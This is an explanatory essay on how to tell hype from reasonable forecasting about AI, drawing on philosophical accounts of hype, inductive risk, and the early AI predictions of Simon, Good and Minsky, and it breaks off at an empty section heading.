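# Accusations of hype against AI researchers, and whether hype can be told from reasonable forecasting

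## What does it mean to accuse an AI researcher of hype?

To accuse a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) of hype is to say that they exaggerate what the technology does or will do, beyond what the evidence available to them supports. Critics have long made this accusation. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper on the field's vocabulary, links earlier hype to the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest declined. Critics now accuse both people who predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match humans across most intellectual work, and people who warn that such a system could do terrible harm. They usually also allege a motive, saying that the researcher or company head wants investment, grants, fame or a say in policy.

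Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and co-founded the online course provider Coursera, made the charge at a conference in New Delhi on 22 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit (2026), he said there were "strong incentives from a variety of businesses to hype up AI fears", because doing so could bring them publicity, investment and rules that hinder competitors. He also called it "ridiculous" for any business to say that its technology could wipe out humanity.

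Someone who accuses an AI researcher of hype is claiming that the researcher's statement goes beyond the evidence, that the researcher stands to gain something if people believe it, and that the researcher would have said something more modest without that incentive. People tend to treat these as a single claim when they argue, but one can be true without the others.

Exaggeration needs no stake. A retired teacher with no shares and no audience can watch one impressive demonstration and tell her neighbours that doctors will be obsolete by Christmas. A stake, for its part, can sit beside a perfectly accurate statement, and Ng supplies an example himself. He told students at the same event that jobs would be there for those who kept learning new skills, which is convenient advice from a man whose companies teach skills. In support he said that American employers were advertising for more software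 engineers. NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There* set this beside figures from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site: software postings rose by nearly 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. On that point Ng was right, whatever he stood to gain. (His wider claim, that AI was creating more jobs than it destroyed, needs a good deal more than one occupation's job adverts, and senior roles made up 71% of the rise.)

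A researcher can exaggerate and have a stake in the claim without the stake causing the exaggeration. An engineer might decide at nineteen that AGI is a few years off, join an AI company because she believes it, and still be saying so ten years later, when she owns shares in the company. She may be badly wrong, and she has something to gain, but she held the belief before she owned the shares.

Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. An accuser has to look at the technology to show exaggeration, and can look at salaries, shareholdings and grants to show a stake. To show that the stake caused the exaggeration, he needs to compare what the researcher says now with what the researcher said before having anything to gain, or with what similar people with nothing to gain say. Ng discussed the incentives in some detail. He said mainly two things about the exaggeration, that technology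 "just doesn't work that way" and that engineers would make AI safer by finding and fixing faults, as they did with aircraft. A listener who accepts everything he said about incentives still has to examine whether the claims about AI are exaggerated.

### Four accounts of hype, tried on one sentence

Scholars who study hype agree that it involves exaggeration but disagree about what counts as exaggeration. This disagreement matters when the subject is the future. "AI will do most office work within five years" is a fair test case, because people often make such claims and nobody can yet know whether this one is true.

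In 2012, Timothy Caulfield, a scholar of health law, and Celeste Condit described hype as messages that overstate the benefits of research and understate its costs and risks. Their definition suits medicine, where people agree that a cure is a benefit. It is harder to apply to the office-work sentence, because an employer may read it as a promise of savings and a clerk may read it as a threat. Ng complained that businesses had hyped up a harm, job losses, to make themselves look powerful.

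The definition can also lead researchers to measure hype by counting how often articles mention benefits and risks. Caulfield (2018), in *Spinning the Genome*, describes his team's study of 774 newspaper articles on personalised medicine, which overwhelmingly emphasised benefits. Kristen Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, objects that such a count cannot identify hype by itself, because a treatment's benefits deserve more coverage if they are likelier or larger than its risks. She points to a similar study of press coverage of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, where 61.4% of articles discussed risks or uncertainties and the researchers saw no hype. Many of those articles raised fears about designer babies, a remote prospect, and gave readers a poor idea of the nearer problems.

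Intemann's own account starts from the aims of science communication, which she lists as accuracy, being understandable, helping people predict what matters to them, arousing interest, and building trust. These aims conflict. Hype occurs when a communicator stirs enthusiasm by exaggerating benefits, or the evidence for them, and so sacrifices the aims that matter most to a particular audience. Whether the office-work sentence is hype therefore depends on who hears it. Intemann allows grant applicants more room for promises because the specialists who read their applications can judge the science, whereas school-leavers choosing a course cannot and may act on what they hear. A speaker can also hype something without saying anything false. Intemann cites news stories about athletes who had platelet-rich plasma injections for sports injuries. Most of the stories did not claim that science supported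 the treatment, but they left out that trials had failed to show a benefit. Someone could promote the office-work sentence in the same way, by listing the tasks a system had completed and leaving out those it had failed at.

She uses "hype" only for exaggerated promise and calls exaggerated danger "alarmism", so by her definition Ng's phrase about hyping up fears would be a misnomer. People arguing about AI use "hype" for both. This makes sense if, as Ng complains, a frightening claim about a product also advertises its power, because the same statement then conveys both the alarm and the promise.

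Savannah Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts as hype any claim about AI performance or capability, and any description of a system, that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means properly designed, reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment and are described in exact terms. By this standard, a developer whose model scored well on a multiple-choice test should report that result and not claim that the model understands language. Theoretical support means a provable derivation from statistics or mathematics.

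By this standard, the office-work sentence is hype regardless of what its author knows, because no experiment or theorem can establish what offices will be like in five years. But "AI has a 20% chance of doing most office work within five years" would also be hype, and so would "AI will not do most office work within five years", since that too is a claim about capability. Thais herself writes that safe and reliable self-driving vehicles remain beyond the immediate horizon of the technology. She has evidence for that judgement about the near future, but no proof. Taken literally, her definition makes every long-range forecast hype, so it cannot separate a careful forecast from a reckless one.

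It works much better for products already in use. Thais cites an outside audit which found that a sepsis-prediction tool sold by the healthcare software company Epic missed a majority of cases, despite claims to the contrary. Read more loosely, it is also partly useful for forecasts. Thais complains, among other things, that AI developers don't report uncertainty as other scientists would, and a forecaster can meet that complaint by giving the uncertainty and the reasons.

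The related idea of "deep hype" has the same difficulty. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes it as a long-term pattern of overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, with promises that people can hardly verify in the present. But a claim isn't hype merely because it concerns the distant future, since nobody can verify a projection of the sea level in 2100 today either. His stronger point is that when a technology has no settled definition or use, its promoters can reinterpret a failed promise and carry on. The office-work sentence at least has a date, but its other words are vague. "Do" might mean that a machine could perform the tasks in a trial, or that firms had handed them over, and those events could be many years apart.

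In *Can hype be a force for good?*, Tara Roberson questions whether distortion and deceit should define hype. Her example is Google's 2019 claim of "quantum supremacy", which meant that a quantum computer had outperformed a conventional one at a set task. The excitement provoked a public argument about the word "supremacy" and its racist associations, and a letter in *Nature* asked physicists to stop using it. An extravagant claim can bring outsiders into a conversation among specialists. It can also shut out alternatives, as Roberson found when she studied NASA's promotion of human flights to Mars. On this view, somebody who announces the end of office work might start a useful argument about wages and training. That may well be so, but it concerns the claim's effects. A clerk deciding whether to retrain wants to know how likely the claim is to come true, which has to be judged by the evidence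 the speaker had at the time and whether it justified so much confidence.

### How much evidence is enough?

Intemann argues that evidence alone cannot settle this question. Following the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, she notes that evidence never makes a claim certain, so there is always a risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Philosophers call this inductive risk. How much evidence to require depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

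Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *a* the harm from acting on it if it is false, and *b* the harm from ignoring it if it is true. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *a* from acting and *p* × *b* from ignoring, so acting is the better choice when *p* exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). If both mistakes are equally harmful, this threshold is one half. If ignoring a true warning is nine times as harmful as acting on a false one, the threshold is one tenth.

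One of Intemann's two main cases meets such a standard and the other does not. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several heads of government praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine based on two studies, each with fewer than forty patients and neither a randomised controlled trial. The leaders may have wanted to reassure people, but the drug had known side effects, patients with lupus ran short of it, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments. Given those harms, she concludes that the evidence fell well short of the standard.

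The other case concerns bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt noticed that the eggs of her laboratory mice were deteriorating. She traced the damage to BPA, which had leached from cages and bottles after someone washed them with the wrong detergent. She warned the public on limited evidence from mice, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Baby bottles contained BPA at the time, and Hunt thought it better to risk a false alarm than serious harm to infants. Intemann argues that anyone who thinks limited evidence of harm is enough to justify a warning cannot consistently call her an alarmist.

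Applied to AI, the argument implies that two honest people can share the same evidence, and even assign the same probability, and still disagree about whether a statement is exaggerated. Someone who fears that workers will be caught unprepared will accept "AI will do most office work within five years" as a fair warning, while someone who worries that students will abandon good careers for nothing will call it irresponsible.

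The argument has a limit, though, because the costs *a* and *b* change the threshold but not the probability *p*. A researcher who believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance may reasonably warn about it loudly. If he says 50% because people ignore 10%, he is exaggerating, however much is at risk. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued more generally that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions, with the values they involve, to others. Richard Rudner had already objected, in 1953, that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim, on evidence that could always have been stronger. The objection has force, and values probably do influence the number. But a listener who is told that an event has a 20% chance can at least apply his own view of the costs, which is hard to do if he is told only that it will happen.

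### Lies, indifference, bias and honest error

The points so far apply regardless of what the speaker believes. A speaker can claim more than the evidence supports for several reasons, and critics who allege hype often shift from one reason to another without saying so.

A liar says what he believes to be false in order to deceive. Intemann mentions Theranos, the company that claimed to run many diagnostic tests on a single drop of blood. She considers this fraud, which already has its own name and rules against it, because the claims about its blood-testing machine were fabricated. Some other writers treat the case as hype.

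In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who tracks the truth in order to lead people away from it, from the bullshitter, who says whatever serves his purpose without caring whether it is true. Caulfield reports a 2017 study in which senior academics, interviewed anonymously, admitted that the predictions of social impact in their grant applications were "charades" and "made-up stories" to get the money. He calls this lying, but Frankfurt's word may fit better, because a person who invents a forecast seldom knows that it is false, having never seriously considered whether it is.

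Sincere bias is harder to see, especially for the person who has it. Caulfield argues that much science hype arises without intention or even conscious effort, because small pressures push everyone towards the more exciting version. He cites interviews with senior press officers at British research institutions. An earlier analysis had found that news reports exaggerated the benefits of brain-imaging research, but the press officers considered both those reports and their own press releases balanced and accurate, and believed they were doing their job responsibly.

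A claim that the evidence supported at the time is an honest error, not hype, if events later prove it wrong. A wild claim was still hype when it was made, even if it happens to come true. Reputations tend to follow outcomes, so luck can hurt careful people and help careless ones.

Part of accusing a researcher of hype is saying that their stake explains the exaggeration. Money can lead a researcher to lie, make them careless of the truth, or over some years bias what they sincerely believe, and these look much alike from outside. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* acknowledges that it is sometimes unclear whether researchers believe their most striking statements. Its examples are the prominent researchers who came to think that their company's systems were becoming sentient and those who hold that AI could threaten human existence. An accuser who shows that money has biased a researcher's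 beliefs has given a reason to discount the researcher's claim, but has not shown that the researcher lied.

### Present systems and forecasts

Some claims about AI concern the present, such as whether a tool detects sepsis or whether employers are advertising for more programmers. Anyone with the data can test these claims now and find out whether they were inflated.

Outsiders may not have access to the data they need to check a claim. In November 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on the AI company Anthropic after four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks there. It found that development at the company was advancing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models themselves. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the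 most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Sceptics outside the company cannot properly check the finding, even though it is about the present.

Nobody has data about the future, yet researchers can hardly avoid making claims about it. Brigitte Nerlich (2012), writing about hype and public trust in science, notes that scientists and journalists always have to say something about the future when they report a discovery, such as when a drug will arrive and what it will cure. She adds that hindsight is not always available to help. Caulfield describes a study of newspaper articles on stem cells in which almost 70% said that treatments would reach the clinic within five to ten years or sooner, and scientists were the main source of those timelines.

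A forecast is a statement about a future event that carries a probability or a range of dates, stated or implied. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their intended aims, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, NDTV Profit reported. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, gave a vaguer forecast that autumn, when Mother Jones quoted him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. One reader may take "reasonable" to mean 5% and another 40%, so if neither happens, nobody will be able to say how far off he was.

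The office-work sentence, by contrast, uses "will", which leaves no room for doubt, so five years will be enough to prove it right or wrong once people agree on what its words mean. Blunt predictions have the merit of being easy to test, but few people who make them know enough to be so sure.

Forecasters who are less sure often give a median date, by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives 2038 as her median for AI taking over office work. She may also think there is a 25% chance of it by 2031, and a fair chance that it will not have happened by 2060. The headline "AI to take over offices in 2038" leaves out this range. If it hasn't happened by 2039, readers will think she was wrong, even though she gave a 50% chance that it would not happen by 2038.

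A single forecast is hard to grade if it is stated as a probability. If AI has not replaced office workers by 2031, someone who said it would was wrong, but someone who gave it a 25% chance may have judged the odds correctly. Grading the second person requires many forecasts to check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance to each of forty unrelated events, about ten should happen. If only two do, the probabilities were almost certainly too high, but the tally cannot show whether the forecaster lied, did not care, or believed every one of them.

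## Were the early predictions about AI hype or honest error?

The first AI researchers put dates on some of their predictions, and those dates have passed. People who accuse a present-day researcher of hype often cite these predictions. A missed date shows that a prediction was wrong, but whether it was hype depends on how well the evidence at the time supported it. Comparing the researchers' actual statements with those of colleagues who had the same evidence helps to judge this.

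Luke Muehlhauser reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker studying the risks of advanced AI. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He concludes that the hype was real but that people commonly exaggerate it. His employer had some interest in the question, since a funder worried about future AI would welcome a finding that forecasts of it were not all foolish. But he quotes the old texts at length, and readers can check several of them.

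### Ten years to a chess champion

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, spoke at a banquet in Pittsburgh for operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations with decisions such as scheduling production. He had prepared the address with Allen Newell, and they published it in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon said that the researchers' methods suited problems that could be stated in numbers and solved by a known method, but that most executive decisions were vaguer. He said computers could now begin to tackle the vaguer problems too, by using heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but carry no guarantee.

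He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He also predicted, without giving a date, that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does.

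Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints enough of the address to show Simon's evidence. One program could learn to tell the letter A from the letter O. Another, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs for mathematical theorems. One computer designed small electric motors, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. A machine at the University of Illinois composed music, and a competent judge had told Simon that it was interesting. Simon called his own assertions very strong and warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

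Simon's examples showed that computers had begun to do several new things, but they gave little idea of how long it would take to get from rudimentary chess to the world championship. He also offered no range of dates and no probability. A careful listener could therefore have discounted his predictions when he made them. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

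Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California where Newell also worked, was unimpressed. In March 1958 he sent a letter, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, which Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) reprints in part. Bellman wrote that anyone who wished to become a prophet with honour in his own time should follow the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." He was hinting that forecasters stood to gain a reputation from bold forecasts. Bellman had a professional interest too, because he had developed dynamic programming, a technique for the well-structured sort of problem that Simon was urging the profession to look beyond.

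Simon stood by the predictions forty-one years later. The computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared, and Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998) records his reply. Simon regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. They can be called successful if one counts the direction of progress and ignores its speed. But Simon had attached "within ten years" to each of them, and that timeframe was the part his audience could have used for planning.

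### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon also wrote one of the most quoted early forecasts, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The entry *Herbert A. Simon* on AGIRecord, a website that tallies such predictions, shows how the forecast usually circulates. It quotes the sentence without context, dates it to 1965 from one of Simon's later books, and notes that no machine in 1985 could perform arbitrary human work.

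Muehlhauser traces Simon's prediction to 1960 and quotes the surrounding text. Simon was answering a question from a volume's editors about whether machines would manage the corporation. He wrote that machines would "technologically" be capable of any work within twenty years, then turned to what would happen "economically". His economic argument relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it.

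Suppose a machine can either keep 100 ledgers in a day or clear 2 plots of rough ground, and a man can either keep one ledger or clear one plot. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 50 ledgers for each plot it clears, while the man gives up only one, so it makes sense for the employer to have the man clear the ground. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in this kind of work on rough, unpredictable ground, in some problem-solving without a set procedure, and in face-to-face services. They would spend less time on an organisation's daily operations and more on maintaining the system that carried them out.

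The economist Richard Langlois, in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), judged that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI research. Langlois was building his own theory on Simon's argument, so he was a sympathetic reader. Still, the essay predicted that people would go on driving earth-movers and serving customers, which is very different from predicting that machines would take every job.

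Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting machines as capable as people in general, so critics who quote the sentence alone may be misreading his forecast. This argument is only partly convincing. The missing passage changes what Simon predicted about jobs, but the ledger example works even when the machine is better at everything, and he did write that machines would have the technical capacity for any work a man could do. He was badly wrong about that, since no machine of 1980 came near it. He still deserves credit for separating what machines could do from what employers would use them for, a distinction that forecasts about office work still tend to blur.

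### Good's moving dates and Minsky's two predictions

The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good handled his uncertainty differently. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which became *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until roughly 1972 to 1989. His estimate assumed that somebody would build one within the next hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not.

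Good saw reasons both for and against expecting a quick success. The human cortex has some five billion neurons, which counted against it. But he expected electronic parts to become small and cheap and to run perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. He also pointed out that engineers could choose their designs, whereas evolution had been wasteful and blind. Once a good enough machine existed, he thought, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow that might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wanted a date because he thought nobody could decide how much to spend on artificial brains without guessing the chance of success.

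Good's forecast meets many of the standards we would apply to a forecast today, but it was still overconfident. He allowed a sizeable chance that an artificial brain would not be built within a century, yet he expected that if one were built, it would be within about thirty years. He gave almost no probability to its taking fifty or seventy years.

Good's later guesses varied. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) offered 1978 "for what it is worth", at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He added that his expectations might be wrong and that machines might turn out to be only "fantastically useful" for finding information. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1964) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. According to Muehlhauser, Good thought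 it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) also called for an association to deal with the dangers.

These forecasts are not all about the same event, so their dates can't be compared directly. But the expected wait was not shrinking. In 1959 Good expected to wait twenty years, and in 1970 about twenty-four. He was at least revising in the right direction, and he knew his work was speculative. He offered no blueprint, and wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

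Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was vaguer about dates and grew more confident. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 and lived until 2016, so he had allowed more than half a century, and he said only that it "may" happen. In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By then he had more evidence, including programs that handled algebra and some ordinary English, but hardly enough to justify that confidence.

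### The remark in *Life* magazine

A third prediction does the most harm to Minsky's reputation, though he probably never made it. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute published in Life magazine on 20 November 1970. Brad Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and soon have incalculable powers. Darrach wrote that he had checked this with other researchers, and that many thought the timetable wishful and said "give us 15 years", but all agreed that the machine would come.

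Minsky denied making the statement. Muehlhauser collects the testimony from two histories of the field, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier. McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and Crevier reports that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, told McCorduck that Darrach had seen no demonstration because the team had been changing computer systems throughout his visit. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

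People who have been made to look foolish have a motive to dispute the account, and Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal. The errors in the article are better evidence because a reader can check them without trusting anyone involved. Darrach misspells the robot's name, Shakey, throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He says that with the right equipment the robot could wander the moon for months and decide for itself to lay planks across crevices. He also describes hurrying after it as it rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour and inspected each room it passed, but according to Crevier it could barely negotiate a straight corridor.

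A quotation from such an article is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, but his denial doesn't show that he was cautious. He later said that he had agreed at the time with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this estimate before 1981, or of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. Minsky's own sentence from 1967 is better evidence of overconfidence.

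### What their colleagues expected

A 1972 survey gives a better idea of ordinary opinion in the field. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were.

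If "give us 15 years" had been a common view in 1970, more than 27% of respondents would probably have chosen twenty years or less. The survey came after some early hopes had faded, and it included people who only worked near the field. It doesn't show what the same group would have said in 1960. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a whole profession was promising thinking machines within the decade.

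Some eminent researchers expressed doubts early. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. In 1961 he said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success", and that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer. Two years later he compared AI to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs over ten or twenty years, but he thought machines that outsmarted people and took over were a long way off, if they ever came.

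John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, took part in the same 1961 discussion and said he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if it had the right program. He also thought that with more memory it might be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.) Pierce called these nice bets and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

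Shannon and Pierce had much the same evidence as Simon and Minsky but drew far more modest conclusions. This counts against calling the boldest forecasts honest errors. Muehlhauser also found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of how fast AI would progress, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write one down. If he is right, the surviving forecasts make the field seem more reckless in hindsight than it was, though nobody intended that bias.

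### Alchemy, translation and the Lighthill report

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early case against the optimists. RAND published his report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1965, and he later expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that the method of the day, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols, would not yield the flexible intelligence people have. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed this way, which made it easy to read him as claiming far more than he did.

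Historians disagree about Dreyfus. McCorduck's account left Muehlhauser with the impression that Dreyfus argued badly, knew little about AI and deserved to be ignored, while Crevier and others say he was right on many counts but overstated some of them and took an unhelpful tone. Muehlhauser expected to agree with the first view because he had low hopes for a critique of AI by a philosopher in the continental European tradition. But after reading Dreyfus's report, he concluded that its criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He says AI researchers hardly responded, and when they did, they often misrepresented what Dreyfus had written.

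Dreyfus gave his opponents credit for making clear predictions. In a later debate, quoted in Work's 2016 science studies dissertation, *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, he said that a mature science makes clear predictions, tests them and asks why they failed. He said that AI in its first twenty years had "forthright predictions" but was "only half a science". Simon's four deadlines were clear in this sense, because everyone could see in 1967 that a computer was not chess champion.

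Governments cared more about results than about philosophy. In 1966 an American advisory committee (ALPAC) found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the lack of progress in AI in a 1973 report, which the government used as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Neither decision depended on anyone's motives. ALPAC compared what machines could do with what their sponsors had hoped for, which is enough to show that the results were disappointing and may show that the predictions were exaggerated.

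Work attributes the loss of funding in the first "AI winter" at least partly to projects that fell short of ambitious goals, which is a more careful claim than saying that hype caused it. The US Congress also required the Pentagon's research agency to favour work with a military purpose, which would have reduced funding for basic AI research whatever anyone had promised. Historians also disagree about when the winter happened. Some date it from about 1973, but Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of practical applications kept overall funding up.

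### Researchers accuse their own field

By the mid-1970s, some of the harshest criticism was coming from within the field. In 1976 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Crevier describes older researchers realising during the 1970s that their timetable had been far too optimistic, and some of them later warned younger colleagues against overclaiming.

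The younger colleagues had something to sell, because in the early 1980s companies began to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow job. One at the Digital Equipment Corporation helped to configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks the hype of this period was mostly about useful, narrow products like these rather than human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, all based on projected trends in computing power.

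Researchers had seen excitement exceed results before, and several said so. Minsky and Roger Schank argued in *Fortune* in 1984 that expert systems largely used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. At a panel that year, McDermott described a "deep unease" among people who had worked in AI for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter," a phrase that originated there.

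In "AI and the popular press" (*Popular Computing*, March 1985), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar complaint about journalists and salesmen. She thought AI's aims were valid but distant, and worried that extravagant promises would make real but slow progress look like nothing. She quoted Joseph Weizenbaum as saying that the people making such promises were "spending the only capital science has to offer: its good name."

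These accusers also had a stake, because they would lose their own grants if inflated hopes collapsed. That gave them a reason to urge restraint, and their worry had a basis. Research reports that by the 1990s companies associated AI with overhype and underachievement, and that businesses accepted methods from the field only once those methods were no longer called AI.

Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, admitted to *Fortune* in 1982 that in the days when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." Most charges of hype show only that a speaker had something to gain, but Winston said that the need for money had driven the exaggeration, and he included himself. He did not say which claims he meant, or whether the people making them had come to believe them.

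### What the speakers believed and stood to gain

Simon very probably meant what he said. He expressed the same optimism in 1957 and 1960, and he defended his predictions in a private email in 1998, when he had a Nobel prize and little to gain from defending them. The email is imperfect evidence of what he thought at 41, since he was an old man defending his record, but nothing in his writing suggests that he privately expected less. He did have a stake in the predictions, because his own program was among the main exhibits in the 1957 address and they made his line of research look like the future of his audience's profession. His forecast was sincere but went well beyond its evidence, so it was hype but not dishonest.

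The case against Good is weaker. He published his doubts alongside his dates, revised the dates as time passed, and warned of extermination as well as promising utopia. He did notice the effect of money on other researchers. His 1959 paper reviewed the work of Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who had designed the perceptron, a machine built from artificial neurons that could learn to classify shapes. Good listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's main contributions, because it had won much publicity and a $100,000 grant. He also complained that nobody had yet properly reported the experimental results. But Rosenblatt had apparently told a symposium that his earlier mathematics was superseded and his newer mathematics was also wrong, which people who are only after a grant don't usually volunteer.

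Minsky's case is harder to settle, and the *Life* quotation isn't evidence either way. Like every head of a laboratory, he needed sponsors, and Winston's remark about exaggeration and funding may well apply to his confident statement of 1967. But Minsky had argued for the same views to Shannon and Pierce in 1961, in front of people well able to contradict him, which looks more like conviction than salesmanship.

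Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have seen through the optimism himself. He thinks he might well have shared it if he had read for fewer than fifteen hours and talked mostly with people like Simon and Minsky. With more than forty hours of reading and a serious attempt to estimate the pace of progress, he thinks he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He isn't sure even of that, because he might have assumed that experts had found a technical flaw in Dreyfus's argument, or never opened a philosopher's report on computers. He also points out that he can now read the report only with knowledge of the next fifty years.

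## Does a motive to exaggerate count against a claim?

Richard Bellman could judge Simon's 1957 predictions because he worked on neighbouring problems. Most people who hear a forecast about AI can't do that, so they ask what the forecaster gains if they believe it. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. It said it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. According to *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, no other AI company seemed to have an official date. Anthropic sells AI and was trying to influence policy, so it stood to gain if officials took the forecast seriously.

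A critic might reason as follows:

1. Anthropic gains if people believe the forecast.
2. People who gain from a claim tend to exaggerate it.
3. So Anthropic has probably exaggerated.
4. So the forecast is probably false.

The last step fails because a claim can go beyond its evidence and still be true. If trials suggest a 60% chance that a drug works, and the manufacturer says that it certainly works, the manufacturer is exaggerating, but the drug still probably works. To reach the fourth line, the critic has to show separately that the event was unlikely. Nobel-level AI within two years may have been unlikely in March 2025, but the reason would be the state of the technology, and it would apply equally to a forecast from someone with no motive to exaggerate.

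The step to the third line is also weak. "Tend to" may only mean that interested people exaggerate more often than others. If they exaggerate 40% of their claims and everyone else exaggerates 20%, a stake doubles the risk of exaggeration, but any given claim from an interested person is still probably not exaggerated. We would need surveys to learn how far a stake shifts forecasts about AI. The critic can still conclude, more modestly, that a listener who knows about the stake should rely less on Anthropic's word.

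### Attacks on a speaker's interests

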